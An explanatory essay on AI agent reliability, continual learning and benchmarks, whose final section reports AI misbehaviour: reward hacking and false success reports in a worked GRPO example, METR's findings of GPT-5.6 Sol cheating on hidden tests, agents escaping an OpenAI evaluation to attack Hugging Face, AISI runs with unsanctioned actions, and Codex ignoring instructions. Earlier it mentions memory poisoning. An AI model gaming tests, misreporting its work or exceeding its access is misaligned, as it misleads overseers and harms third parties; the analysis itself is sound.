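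*No Reset* (Romain Froger and colleagues, 2026, under review for a 2027 conference) turns two benchmarks into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, memory, files and results of earlier actions carry over. The benchmarks are SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, and the one from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in simulated environments that can change while the agent is working. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that agents with good scores on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as context, files and errors built up. Froger and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning on whole sequences, so that an early action could affect later rewards. This made the agents more reliable in continuous sessions, and the improvement carried over to kinds of task not included in training.

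Voss gives no scores, so his report doesn't establish whether sequence training removed most of the loss or only a little of it.

If the result holds up, much of the problem comes from training agents on isolated tasks, and developers can reduce it without changing the network or the learning rule. However, each training attempt would have to be much longer. If a sequence has ten tasks of 100,000 tokens each, one attempt takes a million tokens and 16 attempts take 16 million. Longer attempts also make credit assignment harder.

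Other experiments suggest that carrying everything forward has benefits as well as costs. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five research agents that kept their state between tasks with the same agents reset each time. All five made faster progress on average when they kept their state, mainly because they reached a first working solution sooner. Their final results weren't consistently better. Once the researchers allowed for the earlier start and the quality of the first solution, no agent had an advantage from keeping its state, so experience seems to have helped the agents get started more than it helped them improve their solutions.

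Long sessions can also make agents passive. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers let coding agents run for tens of hours. After a few hours the agents did less and often idled in loops, even though the scaffold compacted their history. Hourly resets helped, with the agents warned five minutes before each one to update their memory files. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that data-analysis agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. Some of that may be efficiency, because an agent doesn't need to clean the same data twice.

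*LongDS-Bench* also reports that a mid-session reset helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. Chance alone could produce much of this pattern, so it is weak evidence about when to reset an agent. The researchers grouped tasks by accuracy in the runs without a reset, and luck accounts for some of the lowest and highest scores in those runs. On those tasks, a second run would tend to score closer to the average even if resetting did nothing.

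### Why changing the weights is hard

A model uses many of the same weights for every task, so training on a new task can damage older skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *SAPD* (2026) measured it in agents trained first on the shopping benchmark WebShop, then on the household game ALFWorld, and finally on answering questions with a search tool. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded examples, almost wiped out the shopping skill. The paper's method, which learns from recorded experience without new attempts in the environment, preserved that skill.

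| Success on WebShop after training on | Supervised fine-tuning | SAPD |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 51.6% | 52.3% |
| then ALFWorld | 22.7% | 57.0% |
| then search questions | 2.3% | 50.8% |

Both methods did about equally well on the last task, so learning something new doesn't have to cause forgetting. *TSRL* (2026) also trained an agent on three tasks in turn, far fewer than an employee learns in a year, and found that pure reinforcement learning preserved earlier skills better than the methods that mixed in imitation. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of things the model already does, while imitation pushes it towards text it would rarely have written.

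A workplace also provides few examples. The accountant gave one correction, and a model trained repeatedly on that sentence might memorise it without applying it to maintenance contracts. A model can generate practice cases, such as an insurance premium that should be spread and a one-off repair that should not. But it must already know how far the rule extends to write them, in which case a note would probably have been enough. Generated practice is more promising for skills that a model can check but not yet perform well.

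Feedback from work is unreliable too. The accountant may be wrong, or a busy user may approve a bad answer because it sounds confident. Someone may also plant false information. Tunguz, in *Mary, Mary, quite contrary, how long do your agents live?*, cites a May 2026 paper that demonstrated such poisoning of an agent's stored memory across sessions. A company can delete a bad note, but it can't easily remove a bad lesson from a model's weights after the model has learned many others.

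If each company's model learns different things, the provider also has to store and run different models. At one byte per weight, a full copy of Xiaomi's larger model takes up about a terabyte, so copies for a thousand customers would take up about a thousand terabytes. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a shared model, need less storage. An adapter with 1% as many weights as the full model would take up about ten gigabytes. A company could also remove a faulty adapter and return to the original model.

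An agent that learns through adapters still needs testing. Pan, Hong and Xie pointed out that evidence of an agent's reliability may stop applying when its model changes. Learning every night changes the model each time, so the agent's owner would need to run tests after every update to catch damage to any skill the company depends on.

### Methods under development

Some methods let models produce their own lessons. Zweiger and colleagues' SEAL, from June 2025, has a model write training data and then trains the model on it, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The article mainly covers a November 2026 experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Only three of the eight reported sessions under that set-up ended with the model submitting an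 edit. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) is closer to ordinary agent work. Its method turns lessons from an agent's mistakes into adapters and reuses them on later tasks. With three adapters learned from three GAIA questions, the success rate on a stream of 165 questions rose from 36.4% to 52.7%. Even if the stream included the three original questions, they could account for less than two points of that gain, so the lessons evidently helped on other tasks too. However, lessons about using tools on a benchmark may transfer more easily than lessons about one company's habits.

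Another approach changes only a few weights at a time. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a network with layers made up of many memory slots. When new information arrives, the method updates only the slots that respond to it much more strongly than they did to pretraining data. After the model had learned new facts, its score on an older set of questions dropped by 11%, compared with 89% when all the weights were trained and 71% with a common type of adapter. The tests covered two question-answering tasks and no agent work. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), a follow-up, also found little forgetting, but the balance between learning and retention depended on the task.

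In test-time training, the weights change while the model is working on a problem. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a version for robots, in which a model that predicts the results of actions corrects itself during planning when, say, an object is lighter than expected. A robot can compare each prediction with what happened within moments, whereas an agent that books an invoice wrongly may get feedback only at the end of the year, or never. Asawa and colleagues note that earlier tests of these methods on language models mostly measured text prediction, added facts or accuracy on a new task, rather than whether a system improves over a series of related jobs.

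Google's proposal changes the network more fundamentally. Nested Learning, which its researchers published in November 2025, presents an architecture called Hope whose memory blocks update at different speeds. Fast blocks hold recent information, and slow blocks hold lasting knowledge. In October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni added a "sleep" phase, as described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. During sleep, the model takes no input. Training first moves recent information from fast blocks into unused parts of slower ones, so that it doesn't overwrite older knowledge. The model then trains on examples it has generated by combining different areas of its knowledge.

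The team tested this on translation into a series of new languages, recall from texts of up to ten million tokens, learning facts from documents, and maths. In the translation test, the model kept almost all it had learned of the earlier languages, while models using ordinary fine-tuning or in-context learning forgot them. The maths test used a model with 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as Xiaomi's. The results on forgetting are promising, but they don't show whether an agent with such a network would do a job better in its sixth month than in its first.

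Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. On its podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital quotes him calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. But *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a 2026 review, describes evaluations that included this algorithm and concludes that they mainly showed how hard the problem is, without demonstrating stable learning or lasting memory.

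### Products by December 2026

Products that companies described as learning from experience mostly relied on stored text. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after the July attack on Hugging Face, says agents' continual learning consisted entirely of scaffolds that insert stored text into the context, and that Claude's memory often brought up irrelevant details. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* reports that Microsoft was adding "procedural memory", which lets agents keep successful ways of doing a task. Google's sleep framework was still research, and Search Engine Journal discusses only what would follow if Google shipped it.

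Some start-ups sell retraining. Trajectory's customers can connect an open model to their workplace software and have the platform retrain it on feedback, according to Inc. Russia. Customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use the platform for contract analysis and company valuation. This is the periodic retraining that Kokotajlo and Greenblatt described, done for one customer at a time. Companies want the service enough to pay for it, but that doesn't tell us how much the retrained models improve.

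Devotion AI Labs, a British start-up, leaves the main model unchanged. It is developing a separate model that learns a company's practices and uses them to refine each prompt before it reaches the main model. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said in Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) that AI systems fail to learn from a company's experience mainly because of how people design and deploy them, and not necessarily because of a fundamental limit of the architecture. Girolami has a commercial interest in that view, as Sutton does in the opposite one.

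### Whether agents need a new way to learn

Existing methods can probably handle a rule that someone can state. A scaffold can store the accountant's rule with its reason and run a program that flags any 12-month invoice booked to a single month. Agents still write vague notes, fail to retrieve them or ignore them, but developers can train agents on sequences of tasks where these failures reduce the reward. Because software or training can deal with much of the problem, it doesn't meet the conditions for a new architecture.

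Skills that people learn through months of practice are a better candidate. An editor may know what an audience likes without being able to write it down, and a file of past decisions captures only part of that knowledge. More capable models might make better use of such a file, but it isn't clear that they do. Sonnet 4.6 got the best result in *Continual Learning Bench*, although the tests also included Opus 4.7, a more capable model from the same company.

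Even if such skills require changing the weights, ordinary fine-tuning of a separate adapter for each company might be enough. The *SAPD* and *TSRL* results suggest that the right training method can prevent much of the forgetting. A new learning method is necessary only if existing ones can't learn enough from the amount of feedback a workplace provides.

That is most likely in jobs where results are rare and slow to arrive. A credit manager who decides which customers may pay late might see 30 defaults in a year, each months after the decision, and can't replay any of them. Current reinforcement learning needs many attempts at the same task. An agent could keep all 30 cases in its notes and reason about them, but nobody knows how close its judgement would then come to an experienced manager's. People do learn from so few cases, so a better method must be possible. But researchers tested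 sparse memory updates and Google's sleep framework on facts, translation and maths, where they could check the answers at once, so success on those tasks gives little reason to expect success at predicting defaults.

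## Unfamiliar situations

Even an agent that learns quickly from feedback has no feedback to learn from when it first meets a new situation. For example, a company might train an agent to place orders on 200 shopping websites, then use it on sites it has never seen.

Generalisation is success on new cases of the job the agent practised. If it completes 95% of orders on the 200 sites it practised on and 80% on new shopping sites, it generalises fairly well. Transfer is how much that practice helps with a different job. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time on a visa application site, and the same model without the shopping practice succeeds 30% of the time, the ten-point difference comes from transfer. Sample efficiency is how little experience the agent needs to learn something. If it needs 500 attempts to master the visa form and a clerk needs three, the clerk is far more sample-efficient.

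Poor sample efficiency matters less if developers can supply the 500 attempts in advance. An agent that learns from few attempts may still get the first applicant's form wrong. A new site is also a bigger change than the reworded instructions in the Princeton study, because the same button may do something different.

### Why rare cases come to dominate

Suppose 95% of an agent's tasks are routine and 5% are unusual, and it fails on 1% of the routine tasks and 40% of the unusual ones. Its overall failure rate is about 3%. If developers make it ten times as reliable on routine tasks, the overall rate falls only to 2.1%, and unusual tasks now account for 95% of the failures.

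Unusual tasks are hard to practise because they differ from one another. If there are 5,000 unusual situations and each occurs once in 100,000 tasks, an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day meets about 50 of them daily, but any particular one only about once every 100 days.

Self-driving cars are the usual comparison. Waymo's cars could complete faultless demonstration drives by the mid-2010s, but the company took years more to carry the public without a safety driver, and it expanded one city at a time. Much of the remaining work concerned rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led Tesla's self-driving research, argued in 2025 that agents will improve in the same way, with each tenfold cut in failures taking about as much work as the last. Rabanser and colleagues also expect this pattern.

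The comparison with self-driving cars is too pessimistic in some ways. A car at speed has to react within a second and can't undo a crash, whereas an agent facing an unfamiliar form can usually stop, read the help page or ask someone. The comparison is also too optimistic in some ways, because roads and traffic laws limit the situations a driver can meet, while people give agents all sorts of work. Waymo also narrowed its problem by choosing where its cars drive. A company can similarly limit an agent to the forms it has tested the agent on, but then a person has to deal with every new form.

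### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that training models on more tasks will make them learn the way people do. He argued this in a late 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*.

Sutskever points out that models pass very hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. His preferred explanation is that developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and they take inspiration from the tests on which they want their next model to do well. That would do little harm if the skills carried over to other work, but he thinks models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

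Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect this student to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to learn sight and movement quickly. But people also learn maths and programming well, which their distant ancestors never needed, so he infers that people have a better way of learning than models. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. Sutskever credits a value function, an internal sense of how well things are going before the result is known. He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning faster, though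 he thinks models could learn the same things without them. He believes the deeper cause of people's advantage is a principle of learning that he has ideas about but won't discuss.

The argument from maths and programming is weaker than it looks, because both draw on much older abilities such as planning and remembering where things are. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours has already spent 16 years watching things move, and Sutskever recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. A better comparison counts all the experience on both sides, and it still favours people. A child who hears 30,000 words a day has heard about 160 million by the age of 15, and Xiaomi's larger model was pretrained on more than 100,000 times as much text. The child also learned from seeing and handling things, so the gap is hard to measure. Sutskever has a commercial interest in the argument,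 since his company has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach.

Even if he is right about how models learn, developers may be able to make unfamiliar situations rare. For example, Patel suggested to him that if winning programming competitions doesn't teach a model good judgement about a codebase, developers could add training tasks that do.

Whether this works depends on what a model learns from its tasks. Suppose every shopping site combines ten features, such as a basket and a delivery form, and each feature comes in 20 versions. Those 200 versions make about ten trillion possible sites. An agent that has learned each version, and how the features fit together, can handle almost any of these sites, while one that has memorised whole sites can handle only those it has seen. Real models fall somewhere between the two. In the experiments described earlier, training on maths improved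 performance on some other tasks and worsened it on others.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of learning on unfamiliar puzzles, believes models have already beaten its two older benchmarks through broad practice. In these benchmarks, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a developer can have a model generate, solve and check millions of similar puzzles and then train on the results, until few puzzles are really new. As evidence, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code. The foundation considers it a flaw that its tests can be beaten this way, but the same training could solve the problem of unfamiliar situations for a company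 whose agent does one kind of job.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation designed its third benchmark to be harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Anyone can play 25 of them, and the foundation keeps the rest private. It made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones, and it uses 55 of them for official model scores.

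Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person solves them all. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

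(h / a)²

with an upper limit. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. The average person also scores well below 100%, because the comparison is with people who finished. OpenAI estimated the average tester's score at 48% on the public games.

At release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official model score, 0.5%. In a game with five levels, a player who finishes only the first, as efficiently as a person, scores 6.7%. A score of 0.5% is equivalent to doing that in one game out of 13. The foundation concluded that models could reason well only in fields where they had plenty of knowledge and exact feedback, and that they were still far from adapting highly efficiently. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, reached a similar conclusion from an early trial of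 the games, in which the best AI system scored 12.58%.

Earlier results had suggested that something other than the model was limiting scores. Opus 4.6 scored zero on one public game by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold built at Duke University, so it could evidently read the grid and use the controls. But it scored zero on another game both with and without that scaffold, so the foundation decided to exclude specially built scaffolds from its official results.

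In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified a more general cause. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history grew too long, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead, as it does in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

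GPT-6 Astra was tested in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with both kinds of scaffold.

| Model | Games | Standard scaffold | With reasoning kept and history compacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Held back | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Held back | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Held back | 62.7% | 99.9% |

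TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different scaffolds. On the standard scaffold, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for models released in the same year. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism seems unfair when applied to the 99.9% score. As ARC Prize describes it, the scaffold used for that score preserves reasoning and shortens long histories, which would help with any long task and reveals nothing about the games.

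With that scaffold and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they behaved and which moves it planned. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation had paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

Part of people's advantage on the original games may have come from the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.4% on the official games in March. The text versions only approximate the originals, because some of the puzzles are spatial.

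### Novelty and new architectures

Astra has shown that a language model can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, which was reasonable to doubt in March. It was also reasonable then to think that this might require a new architecture. Outsiders still can't rule that out, because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' designs and Astra's network may differ in some important way. But Sol's score nearly tripled with the same weights, so much of its apparent trouble with novelty was trouble remembering what it had already worked out.

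Astra's scores don't contradict Sutskever's claim, which is about how much training a model needs. Astra learned each game in few actions, but only after an enormous amount of pretraining and reinforcement learning. ARC Prize doesn't report whether that training included similar games, so we can't tell from the scores whether Astra has learned how to explore or has practised on so many games that few are new to it. A model that had learned how to explore would do better at work that doesn't resemble any game than one that had only practised on many games.

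ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are also forgiving in other ways that matter for reliability. The game waits while the agent thinks, and the agent can restart a level. Finishing a level also confirms the agent's theory, whereas an agent filling in a visa application may get no feedback for six weeks.

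The prompt also tells the model that it is playing a game and therefore has something to work out. In real work, an agent first has to recognize that a case is unfamiliar. The maintenance contract in the accounting example looks much like an ordinary repair bill, and an agent that books it as one never starts exploring.

A high score is also weak evidence that an agent follows instructions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that in experiments on the public games, Codex sometimes restarted levels itself after being instructed not to. The benchmark counts a restart as one more action, but an employer might treat ignoring an instruction as a more serious failure.

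### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Open research problems are unfamiliar in a different way, because nobody knows the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

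Five models made one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in compute, or about $44,000 each. Astra was consistent on two of the five problems it solved and erratic on the other three, much like the agents in the Princeton study. However, three or four attempts at a problem are too few to measure a success rate.

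The 3% score probably understates how often the model could find a proof, because writing one in Lean can be a huge task in itself. An OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof for an earlier Erdős problem, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI had settled many of them that month by releasing over 700 proofs. Solving a quarter of a list of hard problems in two months is remarkable, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems OpenAI's model attempted, how often, and at what cost. Epoch AI complained in September that companies disclose little about how they get such results.

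These results are strong evidence that a model can produce something new when a program can check whether it has succeeded. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because Lean rejects every wrong proof, so a mathematician loses only money when using a model that fails 97% of the time.

### World models for planning

Yann LeCun proposes a different design, in which an agent predicts what each possible action would do before choosing one. He thinks a system trained to predict text does this badly. His design is meant to keep an agent from pressing "confirm" on an unfamiliar site without considering what happens next.

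His design has two trained parts. An encoder E turns an observation x, such as an image, into a list of numbers s = E(x) that describes the situation. A predictor P takes that description and an action a, and estimates the description that would follow:

ŝₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

Together they form a world model. It predicts a description instead of the next image because most details of an image, such as the movement of leaves, are unpredictable and irrelevant. To plan, the agent tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, observes the actual result, and plans again.

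The best-known demonstration is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In 65% to 80% of attempts, robots controlled by the model picked up unfamiliar objects and put them where a picture showed, in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is impressive generalisation from so little robot data. But the tasks were much simpler than a day of office work, because each involved moving only one object and the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate goals.

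Errors also compound when an agent plans this way, so if each prediction is slightly wrong, the later steps of a 50-step plan are based on predictions that are badly wrong. The planner also searches for whatever the model rates highest, and may find an action that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. Replanning after every action limits the effect of these errors, if the first action is reversible.

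Language models can also build world models by writing them as programs. When Astra had a sandbox for running code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent designed to explore unknown environments this way. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for open-source work on the games to a system in which a small language model writes and runs Python. These examples weaken the claim that planning with a world model requires abandoning language models. However, writing programs doesn't help with situations that are hard to express as a program, such as how a cloth will fold or how an angry customer will react. LeCun's approach may have more to offer for predicting how the cloth will fold.

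Program search doesn't need a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a system that looks for the short program that best explains a few examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's second benchmark, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Its sample efficiency is excellent, but these are grid puzzles that a short program can solve.

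### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton objects that in pretraining, a language model learns what a person would write next, not what its own actions would lead to. He wants agents that have a goal from the start and keep learning from the results of their actions, so that they learn something lasting from surprises.

His best-known method, temporal-difference learning, lets an agent learn before a task is over. The agent keeps an estimate V of how well it can expect to do from each situation. After every action it calculates

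δ = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

where r is any reward it has just received. (This version leaves out the discount that usually reduces later rewards.) Suppose the visa agent thinks it has a 70% chance of success, presses a button, and sees a page that cuts its estimate to 40%. Then δ is 0 + 0.4 − 0.7, or −0.3, and the agent can make that button press less likely at once, without waiting for the embassy's decision. This is the kind of value function that Sutskever thinks people have. The critic in PPO does a similar job in training, but for most agents learning stops at release.

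Sutton's criticism applies better to pretraining than to today's full training process, because agentic reinforcement learning already teaches models from the results of their actions. His design would add learning that continues while the agent works, from a single stream of experience.

The strongest evidence for learning from experience alone comes from games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its sample efficiency was very poor, since a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. It also relied on a perfect simulator, which does not exist for settings such as an embassy.

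Sutton's group has focused on keeping networks able to learn. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an image network on up to 2,000 small tasks in a row. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% to 77%, about the same as a far simpler linear model. Their continual backprop algorithm, which regularly resets a few little-used units, prevented the decline. The network was tiny compared with a language model, and each task was only to tell two kinds of image apart.

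Neither LeCun's design nor Sutton's has yet matched language models on long software or office tasks, but this is weak evidence against them because developers have spent far less on either. Learning by trial poses a reliability problem in unfamiliar situations, because the agent has to make some of the mistakes it learns from. Sutton's plans for a complete agent include a learned world model, partly so that the agent can simulate actions before taking them. Without such a model, the visa agent would have to submit some bad applications to learn that they were bad.

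## Shortcuts, false reports and unauthorised actions

An agent that can't find the bug in the shop program may leave the test failing, so the programmer knows the work isn't done. But it may also make the test pass without fixing the program, report a fix that doesn't exist, or use access that nobody gave it. A more capable agent won't necessarily do this less, because it can fix more bugs but can also find more ways around the ones it can't fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on hallucinations, on obeying restrictions and on deception about code.

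### How a passing test can reward the wrong thing

Suppose a developer trains a model on a harder version of the shop bug. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes eight attempts, and four pass the test. GRPO, the training method described earlier, compares each reward with the group's average of 0.5.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Test passes | Advantage |
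|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the calculation | 1 | Yes | +1 |
| Made the program return £45 for any £50 order | 2 | Yes | +1 |
| Used a colleague's password to change a file it had no permission to edit | 1 | Yes | +1 |
| Failed and reported the failure | 2 | No | −1 |
| Failed and reported success | 2 | No | −1 |

Only one of the four rewarded attempts did what the programmer wanted. The two that made a special case of £50 were reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure of success without doing what the developer wanted to measure. On harder tasks, where real fixes are rarer, a larger share of the rewards can go to shortcuts.

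GRPO also reinforces the final message of a rewarded attempt. If the agent wrote a special case for £50 and then reported "I fixed the discount calculation", training makes that false statement more likely too. The reward is the same whether the agent admits failure or falsely reports success, so it does not encourage honesty.

A second test, in which an £80 order has to come to £72, would catch the special case. It wouldn't catch the use of the password, because the program then works correctly. To discourage using the password, the developer has to check how the agent got its result and give some credit to an agent that stops and asks for access.

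### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR found cheating when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

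| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The lowest of the three estimates of GPT-5.6's time horizon is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR didn't consider any of the three robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by about as much as a year and a half of progress.

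Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a user who wants the work done as requested, but it understates Sol's ability if Sol could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success shows how often an automatic check would have accepted the work. Leaving the attempts out would be reasonable if Sol had cheated equally often on every task, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

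Reliability measures have the same weakness because they are calculated from which attempts were recorded as successes. An agent that games a test the same way every time has a pass^8 of 100% and perfect outcome consistency.

The results also depend on how much cheating the evaluator catches. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Suppose an agent passes 90 of 100 tasks, 30 of them by cheating, and reviewers catch 20 of those. The evaluator would report a 70% success rate, although the agent completed only 60% of the tasks honestly. If the next version cheats as often but more subtly, and reviewers catch only 10 cases, the reported rate would rise to 80% even though the agent completes no more tasks honestly.

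METR adds that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate measured in one set-up may therefore not hold in another.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Some false reports are guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false statements likely and that models learn from later grading to keep making them.

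Some facts in a model's training text follow no pattern. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

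Further training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most grading discourages this. Suppose a right answer gets 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing then gives a higher average score than "I don't know", even if the model has only a 1% chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the tests or fails.

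*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a learned judge rewards a model for sounding certain. This can happen when the judge is trained on people's preferences, because people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer now loses t / (1 − t) points. The average score from answering is

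p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. An agent that is 60% sure of its fix would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so it should admit that it doesn't know. At 95% it would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because they doubt that a few extra tests of honesty would outweigh the many leaderboards that reward guessing.

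The argument doesn't depend on the transformer or on predicting the next word. If developers graded a model with a new architecture the same way, they would also reward it for guessing.

The remedy works only if a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and most models in the Princeton study were poor at this. Training with the new penalties might help, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model with them. The remedy also addresses only uncertainty, which is not the problem when an agent denies an action recorded in its own context.

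### Actions outside the task

*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR reviewed the incident in August and judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, their attempt to do well on a test led them to attack another company.

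The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that some agents in its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond what AISI had intended.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
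|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

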